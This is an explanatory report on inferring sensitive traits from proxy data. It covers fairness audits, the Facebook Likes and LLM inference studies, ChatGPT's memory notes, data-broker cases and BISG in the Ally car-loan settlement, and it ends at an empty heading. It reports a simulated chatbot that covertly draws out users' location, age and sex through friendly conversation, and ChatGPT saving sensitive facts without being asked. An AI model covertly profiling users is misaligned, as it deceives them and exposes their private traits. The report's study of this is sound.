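# Inferring sensitive attributes of individuals, and whether group-level estimates avoid the harm

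## Why auditors infer sensitive attributes, and what can go wrong

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic that law or custom protects, such as race, sex, religion, health or sexual orientation. Banks, insurers, employers and online platforms often do not know these attributes for the people they deal with, and some estimate them from data they do hold, such as a surname, postcode or browsing history. One reason is to audit a system for fairness by comparing its decisions or errors across groups. The same estimates can also be used to profile named people, and researchers disagree about whether auditors can use them without enabling that profiling.

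Suppose a lender approves 120 of 300 loan applicants from a minority group (40%) and 480 of the 700 other applicants (about 69%). The difference between two groups in an outcome rate is called a disparity, and here it is about 29 percentage points. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, write it as δ = μ(a) − μ(b), where μ(a) is the approval rate of the advantaged group and μ(b) that of the disadvantaged group. A disparity does not prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in income or debt, but an auditor who finds one knows where to look next.

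Deleting the attribute from the lender's files does not remove the gap, because other data carry much of the same information. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that a first name on a CV usually indicates the applicant's sex, and that a combination of visited websites can too. A model that never receives the attribute can therefore still treat the groups differently, and the lender no longer has the records to check whether it does.

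### Why the attribute is usually missing

US credit law has uneven rules on collecting sensitive attributes. Mortgage lenders must record each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex, and if the applicant declines to answer, the lender may guess from appearance and surname. Credit card and car loan companies generally may not ask, although they too must show that they do not discriminate. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2019) traces the ban to the 1970s, when regulators feared that lenders who wrote down an applicant's race would use it. The Federal Reserve considered relaxing the rule in 1995 and 1998 but left it in place both times.

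Elsewhere, the obstacle is less often an outright ban. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations who worked on algorithmic fairness or close to it, most of them in the United States. Almost all described limited access to demographic data as a serious barrier. Companies that gathered their own data generally had gender and age, but few had race, which the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) puts in a specially protected category. "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" said one interviewee at a social media company.

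That gap had several causes. Privacy teams followed data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect only what it can show it needs, and they rarely accepted an experimental fairness check as a need. Lawyers worried that a company that found a disparity and had no plan to fix it would create evidence against itself. Managers worried about publicity, because users who already distrusted a company with their data would want to know why it was now asking whether they were Black or white. When companies did ask, few people answered. An interviewee in American finance reported response rates so low that the firm used its survey only to check data it had inferred by other means.

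People who don't disclose a sensitive attribute are also unlikely to be a random sample. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, give the example of job applicants who withhold their gender because they expect discrimination in a field dominated by the other gender. An audit that relied on people volunteering their gender could miss exactly those applicants.

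### Counting a group and labelling a person

A proxy model infers a sensitive attribute from other data correlated with it. The best-known example in the United States is BISG, a formula that turns surname and address into probabilities of race or ethnicity. A proxy model produces an individual-level inference, which is a label or a probability attached to one person. A group-level estimate instead gives the share of people in a set who have the attribute (the prevalence), without identifying which of them have it.

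A proxy model can estimate a group's size fairly accurately and still fail to identify any of its members. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 loan applicants a 30% probability of belonging to the minority group, and these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the people given a 30% probability do belong. Adding up the probabilities gives an expected group size of 300. If one applicant's membership has no bearing on another's, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14.5, so the true number is typically within about 15 of 300. But if auditors use the same model to label individuals, the best guess for every applicant is "not a member", which has a 70% probability of being right. Those labels are wrong for every member of the group, or about 300 people.

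Labelling individuals can also distort an audit's result. Chen and colleagues imagine two neighbourhoods of 100 people. The rich one has 70 people of race *a* and 30 of race *b*, the poor one has the reverse, and a lender approves everyone in the first and nobody in the second. The true approval rates are 70% for race *a* and 30% for race *b*, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who labels each person with the majority race of their neighbourhood gets 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. Counting each resident of the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of an *a* and 0.3 of a *b*, and the reverse in the poor one, gives the correct gap of 40 points.

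Weighting works there because, within each neighbourhood, race makes no difference to the outcome. Where race does make a difference, weighting can count the group accurately and still get the disparity badly wrong. Take the lender's 1,000 applicants, each given a 30% probability of belonging to the minority. Weighting puts 180 minority members among the 600 approved and 120 among the 400 refused, so both groups appear to have an approval rate of 60%, which hides the real gap of 29 percentage points. To find that gap, the auditor needs the minority share among the approved (20%) and among the refused (45%) separately, which a model that gives everyone the same probability cannot supply.

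So auditors have reason to want better proxies, but better proxies improve both group estimates and guesses about individuals. Suppose a richer model gives 250 of the applicants a calibrated 96% probability of belonging to the group and the other 750 a calibrated 8%. The expected total is still 300, but the margin shrinks from 15 to about 8, and wrong guesses about individuals fall from 300 to about 70. The model also now identifies 250 people, of whom about 240 belong to the group. With perfect proxies, both errors would be zero. Accurate counts come with useless individual labels only when proxies are weak, so that protection may not last as the data improve.

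### Four harms of individual-level inference

The most obvious harm is that an inference exposes a true fact about someone. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of immigration status in the United States, where being identified as undocumented can lead to detention and deportation. Even if a person has never disclosed their status, their country of birth, language and contact list can help someone infer it. A more accurate model puts that person in greater danger.

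A wrong label causes a different kind of harm. Much of the evidence concerns automatic gender recognition, software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph or video. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) discusses a billboard, proposed in research, that would show cars to men and dresses to women, and asks what happens when a trans man walks past and the display switches to dresses. Such errors disproportionately affect trans and non-binary people. Keyes read 58 papers on the technology and found that about 95% treated gender as having exactly two categories, which means a non-binary person is always mislabelled. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes the systematic misclassification of trans people in general as "far from being a mere accuracy problem". For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people,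 seven of whom thought being misgendered by a machine would be worse than by a person. Some said that a person can at least be corrected, and others that a computer's judgment would feel more objective. The sample was small and the scenarios were hypothetical, so this is evidence of what people fear more than of what has happened to them.

Keyes argues that a more accurate system would not solve this problem, because being assigned an identity by someone else is a harm even when the label is right. A camera at the door of a women's changing room might correctly classify a trans woman as a woman, but the decision would still be based on her body or clothes, and nobody would have asked her. On Keyes's account, self-knowledge determines a person's gender. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive system for defining someone's gender without consent "a contradiction in terms".

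The argument is strongest for gender. It applies less well to race, because discrimination often depends on the race that other people perceive. One consultant told Andrus and colleagues about a platform where the suspected problem was how users reacted to each other's apparent race. An outsider's guess may well be the better measurement in that case, though the consultant also expected a backlash if the company made such guesses.

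Another risk is that a tool will be reused for a different purpose. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, to guide the choice of rehabilitation programmes. In March 2020, as Andrus and Villeneuve recount, the Bureau of Prisons received instructions to use it to decide who could leave prison for home confinement during the pandemic. PATTERN does not infer a sensitive attribute, but proxy models are just as easy to reuse. According to Bogen and colleagues, LinkedIn was already inferring its members' gender for advertising when it built a feature to balance the sexes in recruiters' search results. That reuse was benign, but a marketing department or a police force could also use an audit team's model without retraining it.

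### Measuring discrimination without labelling people

Inferring nothing would avoid all four harms, but it would make discrimination very hard to find. Bogen and colleagues write that organisations "cannot address demographic disparities that they cannot see", and American credit is again an example. One of the few solid public studies of credit scores and discrimination, from 2007, took an instruction from Congress, and the Federal Reserve had to match a national sample of credit records to Social Security Administration data. In mortgages, where lenders must record race, the 1992 figures showed a marked rise in lending to minority and poorer areas after community groups had used the previous year's data to press the banks. Bogen and colleagues caution that the data may only have documented a change already under way.

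Andrus and Villeneuve, who are far more wary of collecting such data, accept much of this. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states and localities left race out of their case records, and the particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino communities stayed largely hidden until collection and inference improved. But they object that data are not enough, because a company that holds the figures can also choose which definition of fairness to meet and adjust its system until it passes, without treating anyone better.

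Group-level estimation promises to address both worries. The lender's audit didn't need to know who belonged to the minority, only that the minority made up 20% of the 600 people approved and 45% of the 400 refused. Those shares give 120 and 180 people, so the lender approved 120 of 300 minority applicants and, by subtraction, 480 of the other 700. In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) propose estimating such shares through quantification, a branch of machine learning that predicts how common an attribute is in a set of people instead of labelling each person. They argue that this separates measuring group fairness from the ability to infer an individual's attributes, so an audit need not create the means to label people.

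A few practitioners who spoke to Andrus and colleagues had independently reached a similar idea, suggesting that a statement such as "X percent of this dataset is women" might avoid some of the objections about consent and dignity. In American health care, experts have advised insurers and hospitals to keep estimated race out of patients' clinical records and use it only for aggregate statistics, though Bogen and colleagues expect that practice varies between institutions.

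The argument is weakest at "and so". In the example above, the estimate of 300 came from adding up a thousand individual probabilities. Even if only the total is published, whoever keeps those probabilities, or the model that produced them, can rank the applicants from most to least likely member. Whether a method can produce the shares without leaving behind anything that makes this ranking possible is a technical question, and the answer may depend as much on who holds the data as on the mathematics.

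Keyes's objection would still apply even if the technical methods worked perfectly. Andrus and Villeneuve note that anonymisation and encryption can protect people from exposure and some misuse, but not from being misrepresented or losing control over how they are described. For example, an estimate that 48% of a platform's users are women identifies no individual, but it still divides all users into two sexes without asking them.

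## Experiments that infer private traits from Likes, chats and phone data

### Facebook Likes in 2013

Facebook users click "Like" to endorse a band, a brand or a friend's post, and in 2013 Likes were public by default. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used Likes to predict the traits of 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their profiles through a Facebook app. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, then compressed the columns into 100 summary scores (30 for a few traits where they had data on fewer people). They trained a regression model to predict each trait from the scores and tested it on people left out of the training data.

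Given one Black and one white user picked at random, the model correctly identified which was which 95% of the time. The figure was 93% for a man and a woman, 88% for a gay and a straight man, 85% for a Democrat and a Republican, 82% for a Christian and a Muslim, and 75% for a gay and a straight woman. It was 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, for whether someone's parents had separated before the person turned 21.

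Few of these predictions depended on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular but only mildly informative pages, such as Britney Spears's. Avoiding telltale pages would therefore have given little protection. But the researchers took sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field of each profile, so they tested the model on people who had already stated their orientation on Facebook. It may work less well on people who are hiding theirs.

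### Why most of the people flagged can be non-members

These percentages are easy to misread. The 85% for party affiliation is an AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) instead says that researchers could correctly infer party affiliation from Likes 85% of the time. An AUC assumes a pair with one member and one non-member, which real life does not always supply. Only 4.3% of the men in the Likes study were labelled gay, so a rule that called every man straight would have been right for 95.7% of them without identifying any gay men.

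To see what this means for a list of names, take 1,000 people, of whom 50 (5%) belong to some group. A model catches 80% of the members and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 40 members and 95 non-members, so only 40 of the 135 people flagged, or about 30%, belong to the group. In general, if *p* is the prevalence, *s* the share of members caught and *f* the share of non-members wrongly flagged:

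P(member, if flagged) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With a prevalence of 30%, the same model would be correct for 77% of the people it flagged. Overall accuracy hides the problem, because the model classifies 895 of the 1,000 people correctly.

The Likes model, with an AUC of 0.88, would have done slightly worse. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of straight men would correctly flag about 65% of gay men. If 4.3% of men are gay, fewer than one in four of the men flagged would be gay.

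A list that is 70% wrong can still be worth buying, because members of the group make up 30% of it but only 5% of the population, so an advertiser who uses it reaches about six times as many of them per advert. The 95 people wrongly flagged get the same adverts, or are treated worse if the buyer is hostile to the group. An auditor who estimated the group's size by counting flags would get 135 people instead of 50.

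### Language models reading online posts

The Likes model had to learn from thousands of people whose traits were known, but a language model can infer traits from general knowledge without such a training set. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

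For the main experiment, the researchers gathered 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine models to guess eight attributes of each user. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (98%), place of birth (93%) and relationship status (92%), followed by location (86%) and age (78%), and worst on income (63%). The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took a 240th of the time.

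These figures measure agreement with a human reader. The researchers labelled the profiles themselves, chose forums likely to contain personal details, and counted only labels they were at least "quite certain" of. That left 1,066 labels, or about two of a possible eight per profile. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 could infer what a careful person could, mostly without the web searches and forum names available to the labellers. It did not measure GPT-4's accuracy on attributes that no human reader could work out.

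After a commercial anonymisation tool had removed places, dates, ages, organisations and other details from the text, GPT-4 still located about 55% of the authors, often from local slang or context. The researchers also simulated a chatbot that secretly tries to learn a user's location, age and sex through friendly conversation. In 224 conversations with simulated users who were told not to reveal any of these, its guesses were right 59% of the time. It got sex right only 68% of the time, so the simulated attack was far from reliable.

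Those models are now several generations old, but people still find this kind of inference hard to anticipate, which leaves them little basis for deciding whether to send a message. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer from short pieces of text, and the participants did only a little better than chance.

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026), GPT-4o guessed 11 features of everyday users from their names alone, including gender, hair colour and languages, with at least 60% accuracy. For gender, 60% is not much better than a coin toss, which would be right about half the time. Still, 72% of participants wanted some control over what models associate with their names.

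### Photos, calendars, contacts and location

A phone holds private records that a public profile does not. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built Priva-See, an app that asks for permissions that popular social media apps also request and passes the data to language models. They paid 465 American adults $15 each to run it on their own phones.

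The app collected up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, up to 5,000 contacts, the phone's current location and 10 photos. It looked for revealing photos, favouring screenshots and folders with names such as "private" or "secret". Two open models from Meta then generated guesses about matters such as health, politics and relationships, and a further step picked the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. The process took under three minutes on average. Each participant then rated the five guesses.

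Participants rated 48.8% of the guesses accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and 30.9% inaccurate, including 17.8% rated extremely inaccurate. About a quarter of the guesses concerned location and 17% concerned finances. Smaller shares concerned medical conditions (8.5%), religion (4.5%), mental health (2.6%), politics (2.4%) and sexual orientation (1.4%).

Some of the accurate guesses needed little inference. One participant had a calendar entry reading "Happy 2 Months on Concerta", and the model concluded that they had ADHD. Others took an extra step, as when the model inferred that one user was probably a Mormon from a term in the names of organisations in their contacts, and that another was probably a Democrat from how their neighbourhood votes.

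Radway and colleagues compare their results with an earlier finding that major data brokers were right about 24.4% of people's gender and age bracket. The comparison favors Priva-See, because a broker has to fill in the same fields for everyone, whereas Priva-See could select what to guess. Almost a quarter of its guesses were also hedged to cover "you or someone close to you", which made them much easier to get right than a claim about one person. However, the researchers expect a large advertising company to do better than Priva-See, since it would have more data, more computing power and models tuned for the job.

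The most common errors were wrong assumptions about income, which made up a third of the inaccuracies participants described. Often the model had assumed that a resident of a rich area earned the area's average. An auditor who labels everyone with the majority race of their neighbourhood makes the same mistake. The sample may have made income errors more frequent, since 29% of participants earned under $25,000 a year, compared with 8% of the US population.

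Priva-See also exposed people who had never installed it. A calendar entry for an ultrasound revealed that a participant's sister-in-law was pregnant, though only the participant had agreed to share the data. A contact at a paediatric genetics clinic pointed to a child with a genetic condition. About 10% of the guesses concerned family members or relationships, and 2% concerned children. Sometimes the model attached a fact to the wrong person. For example, it inferred from a photo of a participant's daughter beside a horse that the participant rode. Such mix-ups made up 12% of the inaccuracies.

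Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate guesses but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. One participant whose income the model had overestimated worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe the estimate. When an accurate guess made participants uncomfortable, it was usually because the topic was sensitive.

After using the app, participants were less willing to share all four kinds of data, especially photos, and 52% said they would change which permissions they grant. These are stated intentions, and Radway and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers. About half of the eligible recruits never took part, but those who did scored about the same on a standard privacy questionnaire as participants in earlier studies.

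### What ChatGPT stores about its users

ChatGPT's memory feature saves notes about a user for later conversations. Users can read and delete the notes, and OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive facts such as race, religion or health unless the user asks. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared this policy with practice by analysing chat histories that 80 regular users had requested under the GDPR and donated. The histories contained 2,050 saved notes from 65 of the users.

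The researchers found that users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to save only 84 of the notes (4%), using words such as "remember" or "store". ChatGPT had saved the other 96% unprompted. About 7% of the notes contained data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often health, and 54% of participants had at least one such note. Just over half of the notes described a state of mind, usually a wish or a goal, though one recorded that a user had been feeling lonely. GPT-4o classified the notes, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with human annotators about personal data only 74% of the time, so the 7% is a rough figure.

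Most of the notes that ChatGPT saved about users in a study by Dash and colleagues repeat what the user said. The researchers had GPT-4o compare each note with the user's history, and it judged 77% to be stated outright or paraphrased, 14% to be logical inferences, and 9% to have weak support or none. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana", which is likely but not something the user had said. In October 2026 a social media post announced that ChatGPT was "secretly writing a psychological profile of every user", but the study does not show that, as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) pointed out.

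The memory study is mainly evidence about storage, which carries its own risk because a passing remark can become a lasting record. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of memories without being asked, and that temporary questions about symptoms had become notes about ongoing conditions, including one about a "persistent dry cough".

Dash and colleagues trained open models to reword users' messages so that the messages no longer linked a sensitive fact to the writer. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. More than 94% of the rewrites removed this link while keeping the intent of the question.

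### Reading attributes from a chatbot's activations

A language model may also encode an estimate of a user's attributes that never appears in a reply or a saved note. Researchers look for such estimates in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict an attribute from the activations. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from role-played conversations. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, which the researchers took as evidence that the chatbot builds an internal model of its user.

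*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares those probes with a much cruder classifier that uses no language model and counts words, word pairs and short strings of characters in the conversation.

| Attribute | Probe on activations | Word counting |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

The differences are within the margin of error. The role-played users revealed their traits in their wording, so a probe could score this well even if the chatbot had not inferred those traits. It may still have inferred them, but testing that would require conversations in which the wording contains no such cues. Whether it did hardly matters to anyone who wants to profile users, because counting words works as well as the probe on these conversations.

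Later studies have not fully solved this problem. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on 442 to 1,282 user introductions per attribute, each followed by a sentence beginning "I think the demographic attribute of this user is". Because that sentence steers the model towards the attribute, the probes may detect more than the model would infer in an ordinary chat.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used conversations with real people, but few of those people were Black, Muslim, non-binary or widowed. In one of its two datasets, the researchers compared users aged 18 to 24 with users over 55, and users with at most a secondary education with those who had postgraduate degrees. Telling these extremes apart is easier than placing a typical user, so accuracy on these comparisons would overstate how well a probe could profile users in general.

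In one test in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a made-up user says they like the gym and heavy weights, and a language model has to fill in the user's gender in a Wikipedia-style information box. The researchers then trace which neurons, the small units that make up the network, contributed to the answer. This could help people find and correct stereotyped guesses, but it doesn't show how often the model makes them in normal use, because the test forces it to guess.

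### Lists that data brokers have sold

The experiments above show what is possible with willing participants, public posts or invented users. Evidence of actual misuse comes from legal complaints against data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the companies claimed to process over 17 billion location signals a day, many precise to about a metre, from about a billion phones.

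Gravy Analytics turned these signals into more than 1,100 "audience segments", which were lists of advertising IDs, the codes that let advertisers reach a particular phone. The segment "New Parents/Expecting" included people who had attended birthing or breastfeeding classes, and "Likely Republican Voter" drew on attendance at Republican events. For one customer, the company drew virtual boundaries around specific churches and supplied the IDs of the phones inside, with the date of each visit and how often each person attended. For another, it did the same with breast cancer events. A customer could also look up a single phone and get every segment that included it.

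None of this required a language model or even very accurate inferences. The breast cancer list could include a patient, a nurse and a patient's friend. The FTC's case did not depend on whether the labels were right. One of its three counts alleged that selling inferences about people's health, politics and religion was itself an unfair practice.

The FTC also said that an advertising ID does not keep someone anonymous, because other brokers sell services that link the IDs to names and addresses. It described a Catholic priest who had to resign after a group used phone location data to identify him as a visitor to places associated with LGBTQ+ people. In its other example, a group used the IDs of women who had visited abortion clinics to send them anti-abortion adverts, which were seen 14.3 million times. The FTC gave these as examples of how such data can be used, and did not say in its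 complaint that Gravy Analytics supplied the data.

The companies settled, and in January 2025 the FTC (2025) finalised an order that restricts their sale of sensitive location data. The order has exceptions for some national security uses and for federal police responding to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya (2024) counted the case as the agency's fourth recent action over the sale of location data without consent. Radway and colleagues recount that hackers stole terabytes of Gravy Analytics's location data in 2025, which the order cannot recover.

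In January 2026 California's privacy regulator fined a broker called Datamasters $45,000, Inside Privacy reported. According to the National Law Review, the company had resold the names and contact details of millions of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and drug addiction, and had marketed "Hispanic Lists" and lists based on political views. The regulator also ordered it to stop selling Californians' personal information. The violation was a failure to register as a data broker, and the decision is better evidence of a market for such lists than of how anyone inferred the traits on them.

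Another FTC case from December 2024 shows that studying a group can itself cause concern. Three FTC commissioners noted that the broker Mobilewalla sold segments that included Hispanic churchgoers, pregnant women and workers taking part in union organising. According to the FTC, the company also used its segments in June 2020 to report on the racial backgrounds of people who had protested against the killing of George Floyd, and on whether they lived in the cities where they protested. It built this group-level report from data on individual phones.

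## A race-estimating formula and the Ally car-loan settlement

In 2015 the US government sorted car buyers by their probable race to compensate some of them for alleged discrimination. It used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers had developed to study differences between groups.

### How BISG works

Elliott, Morrison and colleagues tested the method on 1.9 million members of a national health plan in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity* (2009). They presented it as a tool for health insurers, which needed to know their members' race to address disparities but often had no record of it.

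The calculation starts from a Census Bureau list of common surnames, which gives the percentage of people with each name who belong to each of six groups. Of Americans named Smith, for example, 22% are Black. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then takes account of the address:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race, surname) / P(place | surname)

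The census tables do not give P(place | race, surname), which for a Smith in California includes the share of Black people named Smith who live in California. BISG substitutes P(place | race), the share of all Black people who live in California, which the tables do give. The user does not need to look up the denominator, because the probabilities for the six groups must add up to one. For each group, the user multiplies P(race | surname) by P(place | race), then divides the product by the sum of all six products.

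The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulates consumer lending in the United States. The table below follows an example in the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014).

| Group | Share of Smiths in the group | Share of the group living in California | Product | Divided by the total (8.06%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
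| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

California has 12% of American adults but only 6% of Black American adults, so learning that someone named Smith lives there lowers the probability that they are Black from 22% to 17%. The CFPB used a whole state to keep the example simple, but in practice it uses census block groups, which average about 1,400 people.

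BISG's estimate can be higher than either the surname or the address alone would suggest. *Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane, 2014), a study for the lenders' trade group AFSA, gives the example of someone named Johnson in one part of Washington, DC. About 34% of Johnsons and 18% of adults in that neighbourhood are Black, but BISG gives a 51% probability that this person is Black. The 34% and 18% are both above the national figure of 12%, so the surname and the address each count as evidence that the person is Black.

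Counting both in full is right only if, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. In the CFPB's example, this could fail if Black people named Jones favour a certain neighbourhood more than other Black people and other Joneses do. BISG would then underestimate how many Joneses in that neighbourhood are Black.

According to *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023), the method has spread from health care to studies of lending, voting and social media.

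### Accuracy by group

The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applicants whose race lenders had recorded. It had to leave out another 12% of its sample, nearly all of them people whose surnames were too rare to be on the census list.

| Group | Reported members | Sum of BISG probabilities | Members with a probability of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 151,832 | 88% |
| Black | 11,871 | 14,262 | 39% |
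| Hispanic | 11,073 | 11,516 | 65% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 9,567 | 73% |
| Multiracial | 741 | 2,612 | 0% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 248 | 431 | 0.4% |

BISG was very good at ranking applicants by their probability of belonging to each of the four largest groups. It gave a randomly chosen Black applicant a higher probability of being Black than a randomly chosen non-Black applicant 95% of the time. But an 80% probability cut-off would still have missed 61% of Black applicants, because many have surnames that are also common among white people or live in mixed areas. The rankings were poor for American Indian and multiracial applicants.

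Adding up the probabilities gave a fairly accurate count of Hispanic applicants but overcounted Black applicants by 20%. According to the CFPB, this is probably because BISG relies on census figures for the whole population, while mortgage applicants are disproportionately white. The probabilities were therefore miscalibrated for this sample. Only 33% of the people with a 40% to 50% probability of being Black had reported being Black.

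Baines and Courchane got worse results on about 292,000 mortgage applications. An 80% cut-off found 24% of Black applicants, and 22% of the people it labelled Black were not Black. In areas where fewer than 10% of residents were Black, it missed 98% of Black applicants. It also missed more Black and Hispanic applicants at higher incomes and credit scores, so the people it found were not typical of their group. Adding up probabilities instead overcounted Black applicants by 41%. Using BISG in place of reported race nearly doubled the estimated gap between Black and white borrowers' interest rates.

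Lenders paid for this study and had an interest in discrediting the method, but the CFPB's own test also found an overcount. Neither test used data on car buyers. Baines and Courchane expect the overcount to carry over to car buyers because minority households buy fewer vehicles, but the survey they cite only partly supports this. In 2012, Black households were 13% of all households and made 6% of financed new-car purchases, but 14.4% of financed used-car purchases.

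### The allegations against Ally

Ally was one of the largest US companies financing car loans through dealers. It quoted the dealer an interest rate based on the buyer's credit risk, let the dealer charge the buyer more, and paid the dealer out of the markup. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice alleged that this policy had led minority borrowers to pay more than comparable white borrowers since April 2011. They put the average extra cost at over $300 for about 100,000 Black borrowers, and at about $200 for 125,000 Hispanic and 10,000 Asian or Pacific Islander borrowers. Ally agreed to pay $80 million in damages and $18 million in penalties but did not admit the allegations, and the agencies never had to prove them in court.

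Whether dealers overcharged minority borrowers is still disputed. A later study by Lanning used CFPB data on more than 7.5 million car loans from 2008 to 2013. It found higher markups for minority borrowers and attributed the gap between Black and white borrowers to racial prejudice. AFSA's *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023) replies that Lanning missed market complexities that the trade group's own consultants had identified.

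Because Ally had no record of its borrowers' race, the agencies applied BISG to about 800,000 loans and extrapolated to another 1.3 million. They could estimate an average gap and total damages by adding up probabilities, without deciding any borrower's race. To pay the damages, though, they had to decide which borrowers should get them.

*The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race*, a 2015 Law360 article by two economic consultants and a lawyer, illustrates the problem with a Ms Smith living near the CFPB's headquarters, who has a 20% probability of being Black and a 75% probability of being white. Nearly all of the 2.1 million borrowers had some probability of belonging to an eligible group, so the article asks whether the CFPB would write to all of them.

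In Baines and Courchane's database of 8.2 million car loans, the BISG probabilities added up to about a million Black buyers. More than 92,000 of these came from nearly 6 million loans on which the buyer's probability of being Black was below 10%.

### Choosing whom to pay

Much of what is public about the agencies' choice comes from *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part II* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee. The report is partisan and hostile to the CFPB, but it quotes at length from two internal presentations given in spring 2014.

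One option was to pay everyone in proportion to their probability of belonging to a minority. A borrower with a 40% probability who had paid $200 more than the average white borrower would get $80. If the probabilities were calibrated, the total would be about right, but almost every individual payment would be wrong. A minority borrower in that position would get $120 too little, and a white borrower $80 too much.

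Another option was to pay full damages to every borrower whose estimated probability of being a minority was above a threshold, and nothing to anyone else. A high threshold would send less money to white borrowers but miss more minority borrowers. CFPB employees calculated that to pay as many people as the estimated number of victims, the threshold would have to be only about 30% to 40%.

The employees also considered asking people to confirm their race. Under an opt-out scheme, people would get a cheque unless they wrote to decline it, which the employees expected few to do. An opt-in scheme would require people to return a form first, which would keep out more white borrowers but leave many victims unpaid. The employees proposed opt-out for people with a probability above 80%, opt-in for those between 40% and 80%, and a claim form for anyone else who came forward.

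The Justice Department objected to an opt-out process because white borrowers would receive cheques, and it considered making claimants confirm their eligibility under penalty of perjury. CFPB employees estimated that between 36,000 and 143,000 people would be paid under an opt-in-only process with a 50% threshold. They warned that this approach would make it harder to spend the full $80 million.

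The agencies chose tiers with higher thresholds and no perjury warning. In summer 2015 the company administering the settlement sent opt-out letters to 201,212 people whose probability was at least 95%, and 0.46% of them opted out. It sent opt-in forms to 218,457 people with probabilities between 50% and 95%, and 48% returned them. People with probabilities below 50% got no letter but could submit a claim, and 94 borrowers and co-borrowers did.

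The probability in these rules was the sum of a person's probabilities of being Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander. Someone with a 32% probability of belonging to each of the three groups would score 96% and qualify for an automatic payment, while someone with a 94% probability of being Black and almost no probability of being Hispanic or Asian would have to return a form. This follows from the eligibility rule, which required belonging to only one of the groups, though the Republican staff called it odd.

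The CFPB's *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages* reports a final count of about 301,000 borrowers and co-borrowers on about 235,000 loans. Most of them cannot have confirmed their race, because only about 105,000 people returned an opt-in form.

### The dispute over the payments

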